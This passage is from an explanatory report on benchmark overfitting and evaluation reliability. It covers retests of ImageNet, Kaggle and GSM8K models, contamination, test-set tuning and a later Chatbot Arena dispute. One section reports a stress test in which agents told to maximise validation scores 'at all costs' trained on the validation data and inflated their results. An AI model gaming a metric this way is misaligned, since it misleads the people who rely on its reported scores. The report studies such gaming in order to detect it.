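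Anthropic had similar problems the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. One fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributes traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes excluded the most probable next token, and an older workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround in August.

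Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The company admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive ones and said it would run them continuously on live systems. In 2026, perhaps partly because of this work, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the models were sound. The new problems were in Claude Code itself.

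### The new controls

After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to continue the ablations and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. The length limit had lacked this restriction: Anthropic wrote it while preparing for Opus 4.7, but it also affected two older models. More employees would use the public build. Any change that might reduce intelligence would also go through a soak period, a trial long enough for slow or rare problems to appear, and a gradual rollout, which increases the share of users who receive the change in steps.

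These controls would have helped with different problems. A longer trial would probably have done little to catch the length limit, which had already passed weeks of internal testing. Broader evaluations did expose it, but they would have missed the caching bug unless they included sessions with an hour's pause. A gradual rollout could have caught the caching bug if Anthropic had compared users with and without the change on the same days and looked at idle sessions separately. But Anthropic's teams already released changes to a small group first in 2025, and the infrastructure faults still got through.

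The most detailed later evidence is Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), a July interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. By then, one designated person had to approve every change to the system prompt, and different models had different prompts. The team used a set of external evaluations and a larger internal one, and was adding tests for behavior that annoys users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether to continue. Wu said "We don't have complete confidence" when Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved the product.

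Wu also said that employees get new features first, and that a feature reaches the public only if enough employees keep using it. This can filter out unpopular features, but it also means staff will keep using a somewhat different product from customers. Anthropic has not published how many of its staff now use the public build.

The team has since made a much larger prompt change. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The length limit had also passed its first tests, so how reassuring this result is depends on how much the evaluations have improved. Cherny also recommends a check that relies less on stored tests. *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* (Vonk, 2026) describes how the team deletes the whole prompt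 when a new model arrives, uses the product for real work, and restores a line only when the model repeatedly fails without it. This may reveal problems that no evaluation covers, but only if staff encounter and notice them in their work.

Frequent releases limit how well any trial can isolate the effect of one change. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 releases between 20 April and 18 September 2026, nearly one a day. A week-long trial of one change would therefore overlap with about six other releases.

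Outsiders can hardly tell whether the controls work. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that users began complaining within a week of Opus 5's release on 24 July. One complaint was that it rewrote large parts of a codebase to fix a small bug. The cause could be the model, the harness or users' expectations. Maier objects more broadly that customers cannot check the company's account because they cannot see the controls that determine a hosted model's quality.

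## Retesting ImageNet, Kaggle and GSM8K models on fresh data

The direct way to check for overfitting is to collect new questions of the same kind and run existing systems on them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published such a check for the updates described above, but researchers have done it for several public benchmarks. They found less adaptive overfitting than many had feared, though scores often fell on the new questions, sometimes by more than ten points.

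### New photographs for old classifiers

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs. A classifier has to name the object in each one, choosing among 1,000 categories in ImageNet and 10 in CIFAR-10. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models against the same test images.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that its creators had used. Two of the researchers labelled the images, a job done by paid students for the original. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers then picked out the ones that showed the right object, following nearly the same instructions as before. The finished ImageNet test set had 10,000 images.

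Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. When any of a model's first five guesses could count as the right answer, that model lost 6 points, about as much as the field had gained in five years.

The order of the models hardly changed, though, and a straight line predicts the new scores well from the old ones:

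CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slopes are above 1, so each extra point on the old test corresponded to more than one extra point on the new one. If tuning had caused the drops, the later models would have lost the most and the slopes would be below 1. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops mostly to a distribution shift that made the new images slightly harder.

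Models' scores on the new ImageNet test depended heavily on how the researchers chose its photographs. The researchers built three versions from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, using the share of workers who picked a photograph as an example of its category as a rough measure of how clear it was. Models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the new one used the photographs workers picked most often, and 3.2 points lower when it used any photograph that at least 70% of workers had picked. They scored 11.8 points lower on the main version, which copied the original's mix of clear and less clear photographs.

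Filtering can evidently move scores by 14 points. The main version's difficulty is harder to explain, since workers picked its photographs about as often as the original ones (73% against 71%). One possible reason is noise in this rating. With only about ten workers judging each photograph, some unclear photographs will get a high rating by luck, and raw search results contain many unclear photographs. A test could therefore match the original on this rating and still be harder.

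The slopes are also weaker evidence against overfitting than they look. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If every image becomes harder by the same amount, weak classifiers lose more accuracy than strong ones. Scores of 98% and 90% might fall to 94% and 78%, so a lead of 8 points grows to 16. If the better classifier owed one of its 98 points to tuning on the old images, its lead would still grow, from 8 points to about 13. A slope above 1 therefore makes severe overfitting unlikely, but it can't rule out a point or so of overfitting or, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, a drop that is the same for every model.

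### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It normally divides each competition's test examples at random into a public and a private part, so the two are equally difficult apart from chance. Competitors submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. During the competition they see only their public scores. The leaderboard lists each competitor's highest public score, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform. The private scores appear at the end and decide who wins.

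Competitors get no feedback on the private part, so a gap between their public and private scores reflects only chance and overfitting to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) measured this gap in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these, 34 used plain accuracy as the score, which allowed the closest analysis.

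In nearly all of the 34 competitions, public and private accuracy rose together. The researchers then looked at the top 10% of submissions in the four competitions with the most entries. Two of the four showed deviations of about 1 point. Public scores were too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases and too low in one on speech recognition.

A finer statistical test, which estimates how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the observed ones, did find traces of overfitting. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance. The excess was greatest among top submissions and smallest among each team's first attempt, as expected if teams were overfitting. But the test treats submissions as independent even though many competitors use the same software, and with hundreds of thousands of examples it detects gaps too small to matter.

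Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps. One had not split its examples randomly, and another used brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps to the non-random split and the small tests, not to adaptive overfitting.

Individual teams can still overfit a public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on particle physics data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, compares the agents with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. The physics team's fall of seven places need not mean a large loss of accuracy,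 because a little noise can reorder competitors when many have nearly equal scores. Roelofs and colleagues therefore studied scores rather than changes in rank.

Their result is less reassuring for a company than for Kaggle, because Kaggle's tests are large. The insurance contest had about 60,000 public examples, so chance typically moved an accuracy score by 0.2 points, compared with the 1.6 points it would move the same score on a test with 1,000 questions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, which is a lot if every example is a long coding task. A company also ships only the winner, whereas the top 10% of submissions to the insurance contest included more than 2,400 entries.

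### A second school mathematics test

Large language models add the problem of contamination, which hardly affected these older studies. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, was an obvious candidate for contamination.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) retested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people without help from a language model. The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked whether the two sets were equally hard. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K also scored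 about the same on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either, so its result is little evidence that the sets are equally hard.

The table gives some of the results, all for models from 2024 or earlier. The last column comes from a second run using a different prompt with worked examples from outside GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K score | Change on GSM1k, in points | Change with the second prompt |
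|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost accuracy on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so less consistently. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing, at least with the first prompt. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept test questions out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen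 the old ones.

The largest drop, 8 points, is probably an overestimate because it is the most extreme of more than 60 noisy differences. For a model that solves about 40% of the problems, chance typically moves the difference by 2 points. The same model lost 5.8 points with the second prompt.

Contamination seems to explain part of the losses. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems, a sign that they may have seen it in training, tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the correlation was modest (0.36). The Llemma models were a clear exception, losing almost nothing even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd was another. It lost over 7 points without assigning especially high probability to GSM8K's text.

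Zhang and colleagues suggest two further causes. Developers may have trained models on problems that closely resemble the benchmark, or saved many versions during training and released the one that scored best on it. The second is ordinary selection inflation, which is probably too small to explain the largest drops. With the noise assumed for the ten teams' variants, picking the best of 50 equally good versions on a test of this size would add about 2 points to the winner's benchmark score.

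Top models' reported scores on GSM8K were already above 95% by June 2024, so later retests used other material. Many reword existing problems, often hard ones such as competition mathematics, and check whether models still solve them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this work before presenting its own test. According to 2026 research it cites, AI agents' consistency between runs and robustness to small changes in the task have improved more slowly than their average accuracy.

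### Right once or right every time

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers released in November 2026, measures this kind of consistency. It shows how much a result can depend on the way a score counts success, but because the benchmark is new, it can't show whether developers had overfitted an old one. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, wording or visual details.

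Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each of the four questions in a family. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Much of that fall comes from small error rates compounding over repeated tries. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8% accuracy on one try and still got 97.5% of questions right four times in a row, so it was failing the same few questions almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions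 a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Errors in judging what an image showed accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with images than with text.

The gap between 97% and 86% comes from scoring the same answers in two ways. None of this suggests contamination or selection inflation, because the questions were new, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions, and the original questions were about as hard as their variants. A product team that records only single-try accuracy isn't measuring whether the same request works every time, which is a coverage gap if its users need that.

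The 86% doesn't measure everyday reliability either, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, which concentrates the test on weak spots. People working alone with pen and paper answered 91% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on a single try.

The researchers published 112 of the questions and kept 432 private, so contamination in later models may show up as higher scores on the public ones. Within each level of difficulty, they published the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, rather than a random sample. A later test for contamination should therefore compare the gap between public and private scores with the gap for today's models, not with zero.

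### Why rankings often hold

In theory, repeated testing can cause much worse overfitting than was found on ImageNet and Kaggle. If developers fix k models in advance and test them on n questions, the largest error in any model's score should be at most roughly √(ln k / n). If they instead use earlier scores to develop later models, the error can grow to roughly √(k/n) in the worst case. For 10,000 models and the 50,000 images in ImageNet's usual test, the first formula gives about 1.4 percentage points and the second about 45.

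One reason for the better outcome is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When models fail on the same images, an unlucky sample of images lowers all their scores together and leaves their ranking intact. Choosing the highest-scoring model is also less likely to reward luck, because a hundred near-copies of a model do not give a hundred independent chances of a lucky score.

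Mania and colleagues used the similarity between models to bound the error in ImageNet scores. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

Similarity doesn't protect the ten teams with their fifty worthless variants, because the example already accounts for it. Each variant agreed with the current release on 90% of the questions, which kept the noise in the comparison to 1 point. At 62% agreement, the noise would have been almost 2 points. Versions of one product are very similar, but the improvements that teams hope to find among them are also small.

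Having many possible answers may also limit overfitting. Suppose a developer submits random guesses and keeps whichever changes raise the score. On yes-or-no questions, about half the guesses are right, so the scores quickly reveal the hidden answers. With 1,000 categories, only about one guess in a thousand is right, so the scores reveal much less. Mania and colleagues cite research from 2019 that supports this explanation. A company whose tests record only which of two replies a grader prefers would have less of this protection.

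A third explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear gains. If researchers build only on models that beat the record, most scores have no influence on what they try next. A scoring method called the Ladder enforces this habit, and Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community may have followed it unintentionally. An automated optimiser, however, can act on every small change in a score. The retests provide little evidence for choosing among the three explanations, and all may be partly right.

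Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on both the Kaggle and the similarity studies, concludes more broadly that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores do not carry over to other data. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. ImageNet models, for example, scored more than ten points lower on fresh data, but a researcher who had relied on the original ranking would still have picked one of the best models.

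Even a stable ranking is weak evidence of which of two nearly tied models is better. Two of the top ImageNet models scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. Language models can also swap places by more than a near-tie would explain. The small Math-Shepherd model beat Claude 3 Opus by about 2 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 7 on GSM1k.

### Practising for the kind of test

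Fresh questions can reveal that a model has memorised old ones, but they are much less likely to reveal that it has practised the same kind of question. Developers who expect customers to look at scores on a school mathematics test can train a model on a million similar problems, none of them from the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". In the title of their 2024 paper, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites, they argue that the practice "confounds evaluation".

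Suppose two models are equally capable in general, but only one has had this practice, and it scores higher on both GSM8K and GSM1k. The retest then confirms both the score and the ranking. But the comparison wouldn't help a company choose a model for checking contracts, and could lead it to choose the wrong one if practice on mathematics came at the expense of other training. Hardt's point about rankings is therefore more secure when all models have had the same training data, as the ImageNet classifiers largely had, than when each developer prepares its model differently.

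Familiarity with a test's format can have a large effect on its own. In the GSM1k study, the mathematics model DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved 18.7% of the GSM8K problems with the standard prompt and 76.0% with a second prompt. The prompts had different worked examples and worded the request for an answer differently, and the automatic grader marked correct answers wrong if they came in an unexpected form. The apparent overfitting also changed. The model scored 3.1 points higher on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second.

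Not all such training is cheating, though. If customers want help with school mathematics, a model trained on such problems is better for them. The score becomes misleading when people take it as a sign of wider ability. One remedy is to give every model the same training on the task before comparing them. This shows which model would be the better starting point for further training, but not which finished product works better today.

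### When a product team needs the score itself

A team may need only the ranking of two versions of a product to choose between them, but it needs to know how often each one fails to decide whether either is good enough to release. Suppose a company had used the best ImageNet classifier to sort 10,000 photographs a day, with staff correcting the errors. The old test score implies 1,710 corrections a day and the new one implies 2,780. If the company had relied on the old score to decide how many staff to hire, it would have hired far too few, even though it had chosen a good classifier.

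The absolute score matters even more when an agent has to complete many steps. If steps fail independently and nothing corrects the errors, an agent that is right 97% of the time finishes a 16-step job 61% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes it only 44% of the time. A two-point difference that doesn't change the ranking can therefore decide whether the product is worth paying for. The absolute score also matters when a better version costs more to run, because the team has to weigh the size of the improvement against the extra cost.

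To get this number, the team needs a random sample of recent requests from its own users, where they permit it, and a reliable way to grade the answers. A retest modelled on the old benchmark only estimates performance on the benchmark's kind of question. With 1,000 requests and a success rate of about 90%, the margin of error is just under 2 points either way. Running each request several times would also show whether failures are occasional or always happen on the same requests. The team has to draw a new sample when people start using the product differently, as they did when they began asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

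## Two 2026 experiments on tuning against one test set

In 2026, two research groups ran the tuning themselves, so they knew every attempt and could score each one on data not used to choose among them. Retests of public benchmarks, by contrast, measure overfitting after the fact, on models whose developers seldom recorded everything they tried.

### Choosing settings on the test set

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Textbooks forbid using the test set to choose them. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out that some widely used code does so, often because the official test labels are secret and researchers have only one other labelled set for both tuning and reporting results. Fregonara and colleagues trained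 36,000 models to find out how much harm this does.

They used five benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains photographs, and MNIST-1D contains small artificial signals that stand in for handwritten digits. The other three are language tasks: RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. On each benchmark, they put eight models through 30 runs. A run had four steps:

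1. Split the data at random into a training set and equally large validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, train the model with each, and score all 30 results on both sets.
3. Pick the result with the best validation score and the one with the best test score.
4. Compare the two picks on the test set.

The measure of excess accuracy is

Δ = test accuracy of the test-chosen result − test accuracy of the validation-chosen result

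Both picks come from the same 30 trained models, so only the selection rule differs. Δ is never negative, because the test-chosen model has the highest test accuracy of the 30. The validation and test sets are interchangeable random samples, so neither rule picks better models on average. The validation-chosen model's test score is unbiased, so the average Δ estimates how much choosing on the test set inflates the score.

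| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation, in points | Range across the eight models | Models that overtook a rival when only one used the test set | Models that did so when all used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

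Larger test sets generally had less inflation, as expected, but all five had less than the simple theory predicts. If the 30 results on RTE were equally good and their errors independent, the best would gain about 4.2 points from luck, but the measured inflation was 1.8. On CIFAR-10, the theory predicts about 0.5 points, and the measured inflation was 0.1. Neither assumption holds, because some settings are better than others and versions of one model tend to fail on the same examples. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the same settings scored best on both sets, so tuning on the test set gained nothing.

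Fregonara and colleagues also compare the inflation with the ordinary variation between runs caused by redrawing the data and retraining. The inflation was smaller than one standard deviation of that variation for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. This is only partly reassuring, because inflation always raises scores and so accumulates when ten teams add up their gains, while ordinary variation moves scores in both directions and tends to cancel out over many reports.

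The researchers then rescored their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The validation-chosen models averaged 86.16% and the test-chosen ones 86.12%. The test-chosen models had lost their advantage, so their original scores were misleading, but tuning on the test set had not made them worse.

### Rankings hold when everyone tunes alike

When all 40 models were tuned on the test set, only 2 overtook another model. Both had been within 0.3 points of the model they overtook, and the best model stayed the same on every benchmark. Tuning had raised all the scores by similar amounts.

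By contrast, when one model used the test set and its rivals used the validation set, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. On RTE, the language model BERT would have climbed two places without being any better.

These rankings use averages over 30 random splits, while a company usually has one test set. Within a single run, tuning every model on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models, depending on the benchmark. Drawing new data without tuning on the test set reversed more pairs, 2.5 to 7.2. The order of closely matched models on one small test set is therefore uncertain, whichever set the developers tune on.

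Equal tuning is also hard to arrange in a company. With the same noise as in the ten-team example, a team that tries 50 worthless variants can expect its best score to be about 1.1 points higher than that of a team that tries five. A new model from an outside supplier may lose to a product that staff have tuned on the company's own tests for a year, even if the new model is slightly better.

### When a search ends with a worse choice

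A setting with an inflated score can still be a good choice, but sometimes the search discards a better one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, study this in automated searches that try many settings and keep the one with the best validation score so far. They define overtuning as the amount by which the current choice is truly worse than an earlier one that the search gave up. To compare different tasks, they divide this loss by the largest true improvement the search had achieved over its starting point. If a search raises true accuracy from 80% to 84% and then moves to a setting that reaches only 83%, it has lost one of the four points it gained, which gives a value of 0.25. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a setting worse than its first.

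Schneider and colleagues calculated this for searches from seven published collections. They left out the 38.5% of searches that had almost no true improvement to lose. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning and about 10% ended worse than they began. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches.

Small datasets contributed heavily to overtuning. In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches, having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages a score over many splits of the data, reduced the odds by more than a third compared with a single split. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off.

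The 36,000-model experiment used random search, which chose what to try next without using earlier scores. It therefore measured the effect of luck in picking a winner, but not the extra damage that adaptive reuse can do in theory. The analysis by Schneider and colleagues also helps fill this gap by comparing random search with two programs guided by earlier scores. These adaptive programs overtuned slightly more often but lost less when they did. Using the scores apparently also helped them find settings that were truly good.

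### AI agents that search for themselves

An AI agent can adapt much more freely than these programs, because it can rewrite the whole training method after each score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used Claude Opus models running in Claude Code as the agents. On each of eight datasets, an agent edited a training script, trained a model, received its validation score and decided what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. The tasks ranged from predicting incomes from census data to training a small language model. Most of the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the researchers kept an equally large held-out set that the agent never used.

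Validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout the search on all eight datasets, even though hundreds of adaptive attempts could in principle have produced severe overfitting. Bertran and colleagues suspected that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to encode chance features of one validation set. They tested this by restricting the flow of information in two ways.

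One restriction limited the search's output. Each time the agent reached a new best score, another agent read the record and summarised the method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. One prompt named a type of image network, its layer sizes and a few training settings. A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the model from the prompt and the training data, without the validation set or the original code. It succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints with either prompt length. The prompts helped, because agents with an empty prompt only matched the first attempt of the original search.

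A rebuilt model still counted as a success if it scored up to 5% worse in relative terms, which is 4.7 points at an accuracy of 94%. The test therefore can't show whether a rebuilt model has lost a point or two that the original gained by luck, and product teams often argue about gains of that size.

The other restriction limited the feedback the searching agent received. In a variant of the Ladder method, the agent learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far, not its score. On all eight datasets, its models did as well on held-out data as those of agents that received full scores, or slightly better. Coarse feedback was apparently enough because the agents were mostly choosing between methods with clearly different results, so they rarely needed the decimals, which contain much of the noise.

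### Why a short description leaves little room for luck

The argument starts with a list of M possible messages, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. If the training data and the rebuilding agent are also fixed, each message produces one particular model. The list of possible models is therefore also fixed in advance, no matter how the search chooses its message.

For any one of these models, the probability that its accuracy on n validation examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the M models is at most M times as large. Setting that product equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives the error bound

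ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

The formula depends on the number of messages the agent could have ended with, not on the number of models it tried. To exploit the quirks of thousands of validation examples, a method has to contain a lot of information about them, more than a short message can hold.

With one-bit feedback, the message is the sequence of replies. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence that the bounds hold for all seven improvements at once, the bound on the gap between validation and held-out accuracy is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. A tighter version for classification tasks gave bounds of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps were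 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The same formula gives a much weaker bound for the prompts. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples, the bound is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens and nearly all of them are gibberish. It also applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. The conclusion about the prompts therefore depends on the experiment.

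A message of fewer than six bits can identify the winner among 50 variants, even if the winner owes its whole lead to luck. By this argument, hundreds of adaptive attempts need not lead to runaway overfitting, but selecting the highest scorer can still inflate its score.

### Agents told to maximise the score

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation performance at all costs and letting them read the validation examples and labels. For several tasks, they shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels that reward memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints in these runs, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result.

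The agents had trained on the validation data, so the false gains came from contamination rather than lucky selection. When fresh agents rebuilt the models from prompts of up to 128 tokens, these gains vanished at all 38 checkpoints, as expected, because the fresh agents had no validation data to train on. Rebuilding may still be useful as an alarm, because it caught every large case. It also raised a false alarm at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, perhaps because the prompt had left out something important.

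The stress test changed the instructions and the access to data at the same time, and for some tasks also the size and quality of the validation set, so it doesn't show which change did the most harm. However, hiding the validation labels and scoring the models in a separate program would have blocked the trick whatever the instructions were.

### Noise that looked like overfitting

Research on *MLE-bench*, which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, shows that poor scoring can mislead agents too. In earlier work, choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. In *AIRA_2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested whether overfitting caused this gap by running a team of agents on 30 of the benchmark's 75 competitions.

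In one version, the agents calculated their own validation scores, often on different splits of the data. Their entries had an average percentile rank of 56.8 on the competitions' leaderboards after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. In the other version, the system used one fixed split, hid the labels and scored every candidate itself. The average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

Choosing the final entry on a separate set made little difference, though it should have helped if the agents had been memorising the data they searched on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring had caused the earlier decline. A candidate could win because its split happened to be easy or because a bug gave it a perfect score, and the agents then built on that candidate. Product teams run a similar risk if each team grades its changes with its own questions and grading model.

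With consistent scoring, the chosen entry was still about 4 percentile points worse than the best one available. The true loss is probably smaller, because the researchers identified the "best" entry by its test score and part of its lead is luck. The same was true of the models chosen by test score in the 36,000-model experiment.

### Reporting the winner's score

After a search, a team needs a reliable score for the version it found. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called SIREN for evaluating tuned prompts and similar configurations. The team stops the search, freezes a shortlist of candidates and randomly splits a pool of questions that the search never used into two halves. It uses one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets and scores the weighted mixture on the other. It repeats this ten times, averages the results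 and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

In tests with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, reporting the highest score in the pool, as is usual, gave figures averaging 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. With the settings in these tests, a candidate that is 10 points more accurate than another gets only about 1.1 times its weight, so SIREN's figure is close to the average of the whole shortlist. The best candidate should score higher than that average, so most of the difference is probably not due to luck.

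Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing each method with its own target on fresh data. On average, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points and SIREN's by 0.24. With a shortlist of 6 or 10 candidates and a new pool of more than 1,000 questions, there was evidently little inflation to correct.

A company that ships one winner could keep the repeated splitting but drop the weights, picking a winner on one half and scoring it on the other. But in a simulation where candidates nearly tied, this rule's intended 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with about 94 to 96% with SIREN's weights. Both methods require the shortlist to stay frozen. If teams use the results to write new variants, the pool of candidates depends on those results, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

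### How far the results carry over to a product

Both 2026 experiments drew their tuning data and fresh data from the same source, and success on the task was itself the goal. This design rules out distribution shift and coverage gaps, which isolates the effect of luck. It could not have revealed the flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update, because more questions of the same kind would probably have produced similarly good scores without measuring flattery.

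The sets were also larger than many product evaluations. If inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the 1.8 points on RTE's 509 examples would be almost 3 points on a suite of 200. With 500 validation examples instead of 5,000, the bounds for one-bit feedback grow from 2.4 and 4.7 points to about 7.5 and 15, which is too wide to help a team decide whether a 2-point gain is real.

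Another difference is that the agents in the main agent experiment received only scores or single bits, while people who improve a product usually read the questions it failed and write fixes for them. These developers have much of the access that the agents had in the stress test, but no instruction to win at all costs, and neither experiment covers that combination.

The fixes can also make a system prompt very long. Fifty special rules, each written after a failed test, can hold far more details of particular test questions than one general instruction to check dates before answering. A team could adapt the rebuilding check by asking a colleague who has not seen the tests to rewrite the change from a one-sentence description. If the gain disappears, the original wording may have fitted the questions too closely, or the description may have been incomplete. If the gain survives on the same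 questions, the idea behind the change may still have scored well by chance, so the team also needs to test it on new ones.

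## Chatbot Arena and the choice of the best private variant

Unlike the 2026 experiments, public leaderboards rarely have a complete record of attempts. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking of language models, companies have privately tested dozens of unreleased variants and published the score of only one. In 2025, this led to a dispute over how much the practice raises a model's rank.

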